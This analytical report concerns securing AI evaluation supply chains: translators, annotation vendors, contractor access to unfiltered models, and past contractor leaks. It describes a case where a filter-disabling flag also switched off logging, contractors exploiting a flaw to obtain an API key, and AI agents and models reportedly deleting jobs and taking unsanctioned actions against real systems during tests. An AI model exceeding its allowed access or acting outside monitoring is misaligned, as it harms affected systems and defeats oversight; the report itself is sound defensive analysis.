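The Frontier Model Forum warns that multilingual evaluation material can leak through translators, machine translation services, and annotation platforms that nobody has vetted for such content. It gives no examples of such leaks and does not estimate how often they happen. The Forum also warns that test questions that end up in a model's training data are harder to detect across languages. A leaked Polish translation could therefore improve a model's English score without anyone noticing.

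A simple calculation shows how much the number of handlers matters. If each of n handlers has an independent probability p of leaking the material, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so:

*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

Suppose each language needs five handlers (a translator, the supplier of the translation software, a scientific reviewer, a back-translator and a grader), and take p to be 1% again as an illustration. With one language, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. With ten languages and fifty handlers, it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. To bring that back to 5%, the government would have to cut p to 0.1% for every handler.

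A leak in any language also exposes nearly the whole test, because all ten versions contain the same questions and anybody can translate them back into English. The English original can therefore be no more secure than the weakest of the ten supply chains.

The formula assumes that the handlers' failures are unrelated, which isn't true when languages share a translation platform. If all ten languages use one platform, ten separate 1% chances of a leak become one. That leaves forty people and one platform, and the chance of at least one leak falls to about 34%. But a breach at the shared platform does more damage because it exposes material in all ten languages. The chance of that is one in a hundred, compared with one in a hundred billion billion that ten separate platforms would all leak. This matters most for transcripts, which differ between languages, so losing ten sets is worse than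 losing one.

A shared platform also has more users and is a more attractive target, so its chance of a leak is probably higher. If that chance were 10% instead of 1%, the total would return to about 40%. Sharing therefore makes sense only if the government has inspected the platform and has good reason to think it is safer than the ten it replaces.

### The joint exercise led by Singapore

The nine institutes and offices avoided nearly all of these problems by choosing relatively harmless material. Singapore led the exercise, which tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including English. The institutes produced over 6,000 newly translated prompts from three existing benchmarks and published the translated datasets through Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. The prompts covered five harm categories, none of them CBRN: privacy, violent crime, non-violent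 crime, intellectual property, and resistance to attempts to override a model's instructions.

Each institute annotated between one and three languages itself, but the wider work did not always stay inside government. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five outside research groups and firms whose expertise it drew on, but does not specify who handled what.

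Because the institutes meant to publish the prompts, teams could use online translators, and nobody had to vet translators, inspect platforms or limit copies. Other researchers can also rerun the test. The design was sensible for a first attempt, and it produced evidence that automated judges were unreliable, which designers of any later CBRN test will need.

However, the exercise provides little evidence about CBRN risk. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, lists chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where such collaboration matters most, but the exercise did not test them. Annotators judged whether answers were acceptable, whereas a CBRN evaluation has to measure uplift. Measuring uplift requires subject experts and, for each language, a separate baseline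 of what people can find by searching in that language.

The exercise also did not test whether nine institutes could do this work securely. A single Canadian evaluator made the Farsi observations, which was adequate for public prompts about privacy and copyright. A biological test would need a Farsi-speaking biologist, preferably two, and a secure place for them to work.

### The Iraqi document archive

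The US government once dealt with a shortage of translators by publishing the documents it needed translated. American forces had captured tens of thousands of boxes of Iraqi documents, most in Arabic. Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House intelligence committee, argued in The Washington Times (2005) that many would go unread for decades. The intelligence agencies had few trained Arabic translators, who rightly gave priority to current threats, and only people with top security clearances could handle the papers. Hoekstra proposed declassifying the documents and putting them online, where academics, journalists and bloggers could help translate them.

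The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, opened the archive on 16 March 2006. According to *Office of the Director of National Intelligence Releases Captured Documents* (2006), reviewers had checked the files against criteria meant to minimise the risk to national security or privacy. The government did not vouch for the accuracy of the documents or the quality of any translations. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that about 600 documents were online by the end of the month, often in Arabic with an English summary, and that volunteers had started to post translations.

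The first warning came within weeks, in April, when the head of the UN body that had inspected Iraq's weapons told US officials about a file on the country's chemical weapons programme. The file contained production recipes, according to Kerr's *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*, and was removed about a week later. The rest of the archive stayed open until 2 November, when ODNI suspended access after The New York Times asked about papers on Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency had also been worried, but an official there told Kerr that the agency had not yet warned the United States.

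Specialists disagreed about how much harm the nuclear papers could do. Arms control officials said that the papers contained more than was available elsewhere, according to VOA. In CBS News' *U.S. Reportedly Put Key Nuke Data Online*, a senior official compares them to a road map, useful "only if you already have a car". Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the newspaper for not being sceptical enough, since the basics of building a nuclear weapon had been public for decades. These views are compatible, because the papers could have been useful to a government with a weapons programme but almost useless to anyone else.

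The failed review is more instructive than the dispute over harm. Officials had examined and cleared the documents, but judging an Arabic paper on nuclear research takes someone who reads Arabic and understands nuclear weapons. The documents were published because there were too few qualified readers. Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff at the time, later recalled John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, warning that "we don't know what's in these documents". UN inspectors already knew what was in the chemical file because Iraq had given them the same document.

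When a government commissions an evaluation, its officials can read the English items and grade them before translation. But if none of them can read a model's answers in Telugu, officials cannot judge how dangerous the transcripts are, and ungraded transcripts may get weak protection by default. It is safer to treat unread transcripts as grade 4 until a qualified reader has graded them.

### Who or what should translate

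Cleared linguists are the obvious choice for the most sensitive items because they have passed background checks and can work on government systems. But they are scarce, as Hoekstra's complaint shows, and translating tests for AI models would compete with urgent intelligence work for their time. Few are likely to be chemists or virologists, so a scientist would still need to review their translations. US prosecutions of contract linguists also show that a clearance does not rule out a leak.

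A bilingual scientist knows the technical language and can replace several handlers. If one scientist per language drafted, reviewed and scored everything on government machines, ten languages would need ten handlers instead of fifty. At the illustrative 1% chance of a leak per handler, the overall chance of a leak would fall from about 40% to just under 10%. However, nobody would check the scientists' work, and adding a second scientist per language would raise the overall chance to about 18%. Bilingual scientists are also hard to find. The Forum lists the shortage as a separate problem and calls for investment in training, and export control law may restrict which nationalities can see an item.

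Offline machine translation on a government-controlled computer avoids the need for an outside service and can keep the translation memory on the same computer. Its quality depends on the language. *CREST* (2025), which presents a multilingual safety filter, used open-source translation models for most languages with plenty of training data, but hosted GPT models for many of the others. Newer open models may have narrowed the gap, but the Canadian team's experience with Cantonese suggests caution. Its online translator kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct the drafts heavily. An offline draft still needs a human reviewer, and the automatic checks have to run offline as well.

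Experts can also write new items in each language, which the Forum favours because translated questions can sound unnatural and miss dangers that have no English equivalent. If the Polish and Korean tests contain different questions, a leak of one also does not expose the other, so the weakest supply chain no longer endangers the whole programme. But writing forty items in each of ten languages would create four hundred distinct hazardous answer keys instead of forty. Scores would also be harder to compare, since a model might do worse in Korean only because the Korean questions were harder.

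For most restricted items, an offline draft corrected by one bilingual scientist looks like the best balance of secrecy, accuracy and cost. Writing new items is worth the extra expense in the few languages where the government has a specific threat in mind, because translated English questions are most likely to miss local details in those languages. Ordinary agencies can translate questions without answer keys if they avoid free websites and delete the translation memory afterwards.

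## Annotators, graders and red-teamers with access to models

A person who types questions into a model may get it to produce hazardous text that didn't exist when officials set the rules, without ever opening the government's test. Guarding the test questions and answer keys doesn't prevent this. Officials also can't assess how hazardous the text is beforehand and decide who may see it, as they can with the existing text a translator works on.

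Red-teamers need this sort of access to do their job, and annotators and volunteers in uplift trials often have it too. For example, the novices in the laboratory trial described earlier used models without safety filters.

### Rating answers and holding conversations

Some annotators and graders only rate finished answers. A platform shows them a question with one or more answers, and they pick the best or award points from a scoring guide. They can learn only a limited amount because somebody else chose the question. For example, a rater might see three answers to the question about the dense, gummy loaf, one of them correct, but these wouldn't help a rater whose own loaves keep burning.

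An annotator who can hold an open conversation with a model can use it to troubleshoot. Someone who has burnt a loaf of bread, for example, can describe their oven, try the model's advice, report that it failed and ask what to change. Ordinary feedback work often allows this, because the annotator writes the prompt, compares two replies and continues from the better one. A job that a vendor describes as rating may therefore include open-ended use of the model.

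The hazard also depends on which protections are running. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and some add a blocking classifier, a separate program that checks the conversation and stops it if the content looks dangerous. A tester may receive a model with trained refusals but no classifier, or a "helpful-only" version with neither. Both count as unfiltered here, although the helpful-only version is more dangerous.

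| | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Rates fixed answers | Sees only answers that passed the filters | Sees answers the filters would have stopped, but only those on the list |
| Holds open conversations | Can obtain whatever they can coax past the filters | Can obtain as much new hazardous text as their time and skill allow |

In an afternoon, a person in the bottom-right cell can turn a harmless question into grade 4 material, the most dangerous on the scale above. Evaluators sometimes put people in that cell on purpose, but it becomes a problem when an organisation does so without knowing it.

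### Anthropic's eleven months without biological filters

The best-documented case appears in the AI developer Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026. Anthropic hires people through outside vendors to converse with its models and judge the replies, and uses their judgements in training. In May 2025 it released its first models with classifiers that block biological weapons content, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any of the traffic through the human-feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account.

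About 50,000 people had access to these platforms during the gap, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, which puts most of the workforce in the bottom row of the table. A configuration error had moved them from the left column to the right.

The error was a traffic setting, or flag, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off blocking, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that it also turned off the logging of classifier warnings. The missing logs are probably why the gap lasted so long. With them, somebody might have noticed the warnings within days, but the only evidence was in the raw transcripts, which nobody had a reason to search.

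Anthropic had left it to its vendors to screen these people. It wrote that many of the vendors had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to be the company's label for people who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapons rather than invent new ones. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they wanted.

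### The review and its limits

Anthropic then looked for misuse after the fact. It had one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None mentioned |
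| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse but identified a handful of conversations with potential dual uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

That conclusion may well be right, but the review is weakest on red-teaming, where the danger was greatest. Anthropic itself named red-teaming as the role a malicious applicant would want, and such a person's conversations would be among the 378, of which staff read 30. If ten of the 378 had come from somebody with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Reading more might not have helped much, because a red-teamer's job is to imitate an attacker, so an honest red-teamer's transcript can look the same as an attacker's.

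The search also relied on Sonnet 5 to spot problems from what people typed, so it could have missed hazardous answers to bland questions. According to ai.rud.is, the review covered retained transcripts, so it couldn't find anything in conversations that Anthropic no longer had. No one outside the company had audited the result when the report appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an external review of these reports but had not asked for one.

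Anthropic's reassurance rests partly on the conversations being mostly short, because the company believes that a would-be weapon maker needs repeated help over weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* that sustained help is riskier, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on only one problem, or a few. In the earlier five-step example, an answer that made one step certain added only about three percentage points to a beginner's chance of finishing, but the same answer raises that chance from 50% to 100% for someone who has already mastered the other four steps.

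Several short conversations can also be parts of one project. Anthropic has argued for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days because the steps of a weapons project may each look harmless and reveal a pattern only together. The same argument applies to its own review. The published counts are of transcripts, not people, and a worker with thousands of exchanges could have spread one project over many short chats. A better search would have grouped the transcripts by person before looking for patterns.

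Anthropic said it had fixed the fault, according to a news report on Webull. The fix makes a job at a vendor less useful to a malicious applicant, but no harder to get. The company also corrected its previous risk report, from February 2026, which it now says "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low for the period the report covered.

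The discovery made Anthropic think it more likely that it has other gaps it doesn't know about, and thezvi considers this the right worry. The same report supports the worry with a case that didn't involve vendors. AI agents working for an Anthropic employee, outside the company's monitoring, deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

### The contractors who obtained a key

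Anthropic reported another incident on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a company's models. The contractors had then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them Mythos Preview could be used without biological classifiers.

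Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. Anthropic checked the contractors' activity logs and considered the risk low. thezvi agrees that a weapons project was unlikely and worries more about distillation, which is training another model on the original's answers. The distilled model could have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

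Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but its response began with a tip, and without one the contractors might have kept their access for longer. The contractors also already worked for the vendors, so any checks the vendors had made on them did not prevent the incident. Employers can't use a hiring check to predict what someone will do after finding a flaw in the software.

### What screening can test

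Vendors can run four fairly cheap checks on an applicant:

- An identity check compares a document with a face. It catches false names, but a worker who passes can still lend or sell the account to somebody else.
- A credential check confirms a degree or professional licence. It catches impostors, but a real chemist with bad intentions passes easily.
- An employment check confirms past jobs. It catches an invented career and reveals little about somebody who has just graduated.
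- A sanctions check compares the name with government lists of people and organisations under restrictions. It catches only those whom a government has already identified.

None of these checks tests intent. For CBRN work, the credential check also selects people with the training to use what they obtain. Because the evaluation needs experts, governments can reduce this risk only by limiting what each expert can access.

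Screening is harder when there are many applicants. As an invented example, suppose that five of 50,000 applicants are malicious, and that a check catches 80% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. The check would stop four of the five and turn away about 500 honest people. A vendor paid to supply workers quickly has a strong incentive to loosen such a check, particularly because others would bear most of the harm from a bad hire.

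A government test that needs 40 people can screen them much more strictly. Even a severe check that wrongly rejected one honest applicant in ten would lose only four or five candidates, so the government can require references, interviews and, for the most sensitive work, a formal security clearance. But it must know who the 40 people are. When a contractor hires an annotation company that finds its own workers, officials may never see a list of names.

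### What carries over to government testing

Anthropic's figures come from a company training a general-purpose product, and governments shouldn't apply them directly to their own contracts. Anthropic's contractors presumably spent most of their time on subjects other than biology, and the review could work only because conversations about pathogens stood out. In a CBRN evaluation, nearly every conversation is about something dangerous, so a classifier would flag nearly all of them and the flags wouldn't help identify who was misusing the model.

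A government can instead compare each conversation with the worker's assignment. If the task is to find out whether a model will explain fermentation, a long exchange about how to package and ship bread needs an explanation. Someone has to read the transcripts to notice this, which is feasible at the scale of government work. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark has at least 18,000 answers, far fewer than 133 million exchanges. At five minutes per answer, one qualified person could read 18,000 in 1,500 hours, which is less than a year's work. Red-team conversations are longer, but there are usually fewer of them.

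The finding of no misuse is the least applicable finding to a government's red-teamers, because it concerns mostly short conversations by a general workforce. Red-teamers are specialists whose task is to get the most dangerous answer the model can give. Their sessions are likely to be longer and to stay on one subject, which is the pattern Anthropic considers risky.

The way the safeguards failed is much more relevant, because government evaluators deliberately ask developers for the unfiltered access that Anthropic's contractors had by accident. Anthropic's voluntary commitments page lists the British and American government institutes among the outside organisations that have tested its models. To give an institute unfiltered access, the developer has to change a setting for the institute's account, and any contractor who works through that account gets the same access. If the setting also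 turns off logging, or stays on after the test ends, the government may have no way to tell. This could happen with any developer, and The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

Blocking and logging should have separate switches, so that a tester who needs the filters off still leaves a record. Someone should also test the switches regularly. An official could agree with the developer on a harmless phrase that the classifier must always stop, send it through every contractor account once a week, and check that blocking and logging work as intended on each one. A test like this on Anthropic's platforms could have revealed the gap within a week.

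In its February report, Anthropic assessed its models and its public product but overlooked the 50,000 people who were using the models through vendors. A government could easily make the same mistake by carefully assessing the risks of the test items but not those of the accounts that contractors use to access the models.

### Matching access to security

Researchers who study outside evaluators mostly argue for giving them more access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, complain that evaluators often get too little access and information, and only days to work. The UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such restrictions can cause false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.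 A government that cuts its contractors' access to prevent leaks may therefore get less reliable results.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. AL1 gives evaluators black-box access (they can send prompts and see the outputs) and minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update. AL2 adds grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words) and substantial information. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 gives white-box access (the full internals and the ability to fine-tune the model by training it further) and comprehensive information. It might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the release decision depends on the results.

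These levels are useful for negotiating with a developer, but they are a poor guide to how carefully to vet a contractor. They measure how much of a model's internals an evaluator can see, and a person can get a dangerous answer without seeing any of them. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models and disabled classifiers as possible forms of black-box access. A red-teamer at the lowest level may therefore hold the most hazardous conversations in the programme, while a specialist at AL2 might study word probabilities on harmless questions. White-box access adds a danger of its own, because someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to train away its refusals.

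The technical tools in this literature are similarly limited because they mainly protect the developer's secrets. Structured access lets evaluators run advanced tests through a controlled interface without holding the model's weights. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, can hide sensitive information while a program uses it. But a tester who receives a dangerous answer still has it, even if the interface is perfectly secure.

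Charnock and colleagues suggest ordinary controls from other industries that are more useful here: temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role requires, separation of duties, personnel screening, and audit trails that record who did what. Separation of duties is especially important in a CBRN test because someone with both the model and an expert-checked answer key can use the key to catch the model's errors, then ask the model to fill in whatever the key leaves out. The people who converse with the model should therefore not have the answer keys, and those who grade against the keys don't need an account on the model.

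An unfiltered model can also do damage that no human intended. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to ai.rud.is, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets across ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes separate incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment connected them to the internet. Anthropic has since asked all outside groups that test its unreleased models with weakened cyber protections to promise to follow recommended precautions. These incidents involved hacking, but an unfiltered model in a CBRN test may hold hazardous answers in its working files, so it shouldn't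 have an open internet connection either.

It makes sense for a government to set the controls by cell of the table and leave the AL level for the developer to negotiate. People who rate fixed answers need controls suited to the grade of those answers, and they don't need an account on the model. People who converse with a filtered model need their own named accounts and full logging. Only a short list of people approved by the government itself should converse with an unfiltered model. Their accounts should expire when the assignment ends, and a second expert should read the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards take up staff time, and this last group would take up the most. An institute with one qualified reader can supervise only a few red-teamers using unfiltered models, and running a smaller exercise would be safer than leaving transcripts unread.

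## What past leaks by contractors and data vendors show

Contractors and data vendors have lost control of confidential material through careless sharing, stolen passwords and deliberate disclosure. As far as is publicly known, none of the cases below involved CBRN evaluation items. But several involved the kinds of firms, software or jobs that government tests depend on, so they are a reasonable guide to how such items might leak.

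### Scale AI's open documents

Scale AI, the company behind the DualChem chemistry benchmark, kept many of its instructions for annotators in Google Docs. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that anyone with the link could open them without signing in. Its reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents about Scale's work for Google, Meta and xAI, including at least seven Google manuals marked "confidential". Other files listed workers' names and private email addresses, and anyone with the link could edit some of the documents.

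Some of the files described work on Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, so they were probably more than a year old when the reporters found them. Their only protection was a "confidential" label, which might discourage honest readers from passing a file on but did not stop anyone with the link from opening it. Public links are tempting for a firm with thousands of short-term workers because nobody has to grant and remove access for each one. But Google Docs does not identify visitors who have not signed in, so Scale would have struggled to find out who had read which files.

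Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing from its systems. Doing so earlier would have prevented the leak and cost almost nothing. Scale's best-known loss of business, OpenAI's departure, was already under way, so the leak did not cause it. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported OpenAI's decision several days before the documents came to light.

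An annotator's manual usually explains the task with a sample question, a good answer and a bad one. For the sourdough test, the manual would include the question about the gummy loaf with its key and scoring guide, which is grade 3 material on the scale above. A contractor could secure its database of test items and still reveal some of them in the instructions.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and check data for AI developers, which is close to what an evaluation contractor does. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In late March 2026, Mercor was hit by an attack that began with software made by others.

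The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how a hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. This gave the group the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to many companies' AI models. TeamPCP then published two altered versions of LiteLLM, which sent the group passwords and access keys from any computer that ran them. An evaluator might well use such a library to put the same question to each model.

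The altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes on average, although many of the downloads during that time would have fetched an older version.

A second gang, Lapsus$, announced on 30 March that it had four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, found it unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Mercor confirmed a breach within two days and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, lists Mercor as the first confirmed victim to come forward. At most about a week passed between the altered release and the public claim of theft, which is quick compared with the other cases here.

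Outsiders have not established exactly what the thieves took. Court filings and the hackers' claims list 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These files add up to the claimed total, and none is obviously a customer's dataset. The personal details may include the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

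That is little reassurance, because text files are small. The questions, keys and scoring guides for a 600-question test would fit in a few megabytes, about a millionth of the stolen data. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the stolen data included customers' datasets, and Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it is unclear how much annotated data the breach exposed.

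If the vendor worked on CBRN tests, the user database would be dangerous by itself, because an attacker could use it to identify experts to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Attackers can also use stolen data to damage whatever it was made for. Halborn (2026), a security firm, warns that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help an attacker poison it by slipping in corrupt examples. Similarly, someone could train a model on stolen test questions, which would make its score on the test meaningless.

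Mercor's confidentiality promises to its customers could not prevent someone from using a stolen password. Lisa Gill, who filed a class action against the company on 1 April, alleges that Mercor relied on LiteLLM without monitoring it sufficiently. Waiting a few days before installing any new version would have kept out both altered releases, because LiteLLM's maintainers or the package site removed them well within that time. However, such a rule also delays urgent security fixes.

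The Next Web reported that CERT-EU, the team that handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, attributed a breach at the European Commission to the same campaign. Moving every file from the contractors to a customer such as the Commission would therefore not have fully protected the files either.

### How Mercor's customers reacted

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Meta had still not resumed that work by late July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

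Losing a customer as large as Meta did Mercor surprisingly little harm. According to the same summary, Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July the company was discussing a new investment at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October. If Meta's departure did so little harm, a government with an order worth a few hundred thousand dollars cannot expect the threat of leaving to make a vendor careful. It would have to check the vendor's security itself before handing anything over.

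Kannegieter instead wants the US government to protect important data firms, much as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, already offers security services to defence contractors. Lapsus$ was reportedly asking $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the data, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce such material, so buying stolen data is far cheaper than producing it. Government protection makes sense for a vendor that holds answer keys, although it would do nothing about dishonest staff.

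Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that a Mercor employee who embezzled company funds was an early hire and the lead manager on the Anthropic account. Mercor dismissed the manager. The offence was theft of money, but someone running the work for one of the company's most important clients would have had easy access to data.

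### Mercor's Chinese clients

A vendor can put one client's material at risk by working for another. In December 2026 the founders of two rival firms, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account of a Forbes story, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese clients, said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

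The accusers compete with Mercor for the same customers, and their criticism does not prove that one client's data reached another. On present evidence, this is a case of conflicting interests rather than a leak.

Mercor does sell to Chinese labs. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk put them at about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. This is higher than the chief executive's figure, but the two may cover different periods. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans for an office in Asia to win more clients there, including Chinese developers.

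Nobody seems to know precisely how big the whole market is. Forbes reported in August that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Roko's Basilisk traces the number to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the figure covers a broader category than the simulated training environments some of these vendors also sell.

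Selling a Chinese client new data is different from handing over an American client's data, but the distinction is hard to enforce when the same experts do both jobs. Suppose the baker who wrote forty fermentation questions for a government writes bread questions for a foreign developer a month later, on the same platform. The baker could produce something very like the old test without copying any files. A confidentiality agreement may cover what the baker remembers, but nobody can check whether the baker is keeping to it. The developer could train on the new questions in good faith and get an inflated score on the government's test.

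*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as firms that reportedly serve Chinese labs. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, says in the article that such firms should stop if they want US government contracts. A ban would remove the conflict, but it would also shrink an already small pool of suppliers. For a CBRN test, it may be enough to keep the individual experts off related work for other clients for a year or two, wherever those clients are, because an American or European competitor could spoil the test just as easily as a Chinese one.

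### One testing vendor, three developers

In the summer of 2026, models from several AI companies got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incidents at those three developers involved the same outside supplier, apparently Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for hacking ability. The incidents are relevant here because one supplier's arrangements may have failed three clients at about the same time, although they were not leaks of CBRN material.

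In Anthropic's case, the control was the test environment, which was misconfigured and let the models reach the internet. A client that hires a specialist tends to trust it to set up a safe environment, since that is part of what the client is paying for. If three clients trust the same specialist in this way, one wrong setting can remove the protection for all three. Anthropic now asks some outside testers to promise precautions, but an independent check before each run helps more, because people who misconfigure an environment generally believe they have configured it properly.

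Governments that share a supplier such as SecureBio may never talk to each other about it. If one discovers a fault in the supplier's systems, the others need to hear about it the same day. Ordinary confidentiality terms can hinder this, since they often forbid a supplier to discuss one client's affairs with another.

### Five people with clearances

The vendors in these cases mostly lost material by accident. Contractors with security clearances have also deliberately taken or passed on secrets, and US court and government records describe several such cases in detail.

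Edward Snowden was a systems administrator at the NSA, first through Dell and then through Booz Allen Hamilton. According to a 2016 review by the House intelligence committee, he began mass downloads in July 2012 and removed about 1.5 million documents. His supporters dispute much of the review. The NSA had not caught him when the first newspaper stories appeared in June 2013. Administrators could access far more material than their jobs required and copy it in bulk without anyone else's approval.

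The NSA then set out to require two people for the most sensitive kinds of access, but the Defense Department's inspector general found in 2016 that it had not fully done so. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. Many people regard his disclosures as a public service, and Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. His motive matters little for the design of controls, because a spy could have used the same access just as easily.

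Harold Martin worked at several agencies through at least seven contractors between 1993 and 2016. According to the Justice Department's summary of his plea agreement, he stole papers and digital files from the late 1990s until August 2016 and kept them in his home and car in Maryland. Nobody noticed for close to twenty years, until cryptic Twitter messages led investigators to him. Prosecutors charged him with keeping the material, not with giving it to anyone, and he received nine years in prison. Searching his bag as he left work would have revealed more to the government than background checks, which look into a person's past and finances.

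In May 2017, Reality Winner, a former Air Force linguist, printed a top-secret report on Russian interference in the 2016 election and mailed it to a news outlet. She had been working for a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia for about three months. According to the FBI's affidavit, she admitted that she had no need to know what was in the report. The government learned of the leak about three weeks later, when the outlet contacted it. Printing records showed that six people had printed the report, and of their work computers, only Winner's had been used to email the outlet. The FBI arrested her within days, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months. Investigators could identify her from these records, but nothing had stopped someone in her job from opening the report.

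The other two were contract linguists. Contractors in that role might translate a government's most sensitive evaluation items. Shamai Leibowitz began working for the FBI in January 2009. In April he gave five documents classified as secret to a blogger, who published information from them. He remained in the job until August, pleaded guilty in December and received a 20-month sentence.

Mariam Thompson held a top-secret clearance while working for American special forces in Erbil, Iraq. According to the Justice Department, her activity on the classified network changed abruptly on 30 December 2019. Over the next six weeks she opened dozens of files that contained secret informants' real names and photographs. She passed the identities of at least eight informants to a man with links to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The FBI arrested her in February 2020, and a court later sentenced her to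 23 years in prison.

Thompson memorised details, wrote them down afterwards and showed her notes on a video call. Blocking printers and memory sticks would not have stopped her, nor would it stop a translator who remembers the decisive line in an answer key. Limiting how much each person reads does help, because a translator who sees four of the forty fermentation questions can pass on only those four.

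### The control that would have stopped each leak

The last column of this table is a judgement made with hindsight, and some of the entries are surer than others.

| Cause | Case | Control in place | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless sharing | Scale AI | "Confidential" labels | Access only for named people who sign in |
| Outside intrusion | Mercor | Trust in a widely used library | A delay before installing new versions |
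| Conflicting customers | Mercor's Chinese clients (no leak shown) | The company's own assurances | Separate experts for each client |
| Dependence on one supplier | The 2026 cybersecurity tests (no CBRN leak) | The vendor's test environment | An independent check of the internet connection before each run |
| Deliberate bulk copying | Snowden | Clearance | A second person's approval for large downloads |
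| Deliberate removal over many years | Martin | Clearance | Searches at the exit and blocked copying to portable drives |
| Deliberate leak of a document outside the job | Winner | Clearance and printing records | Access only to assigned subjects |
| Deliberate leak by a linguist | Leibowitz | Clearance | Nothing certain; blocked copying might have kept the documents in, but not what he remembered |
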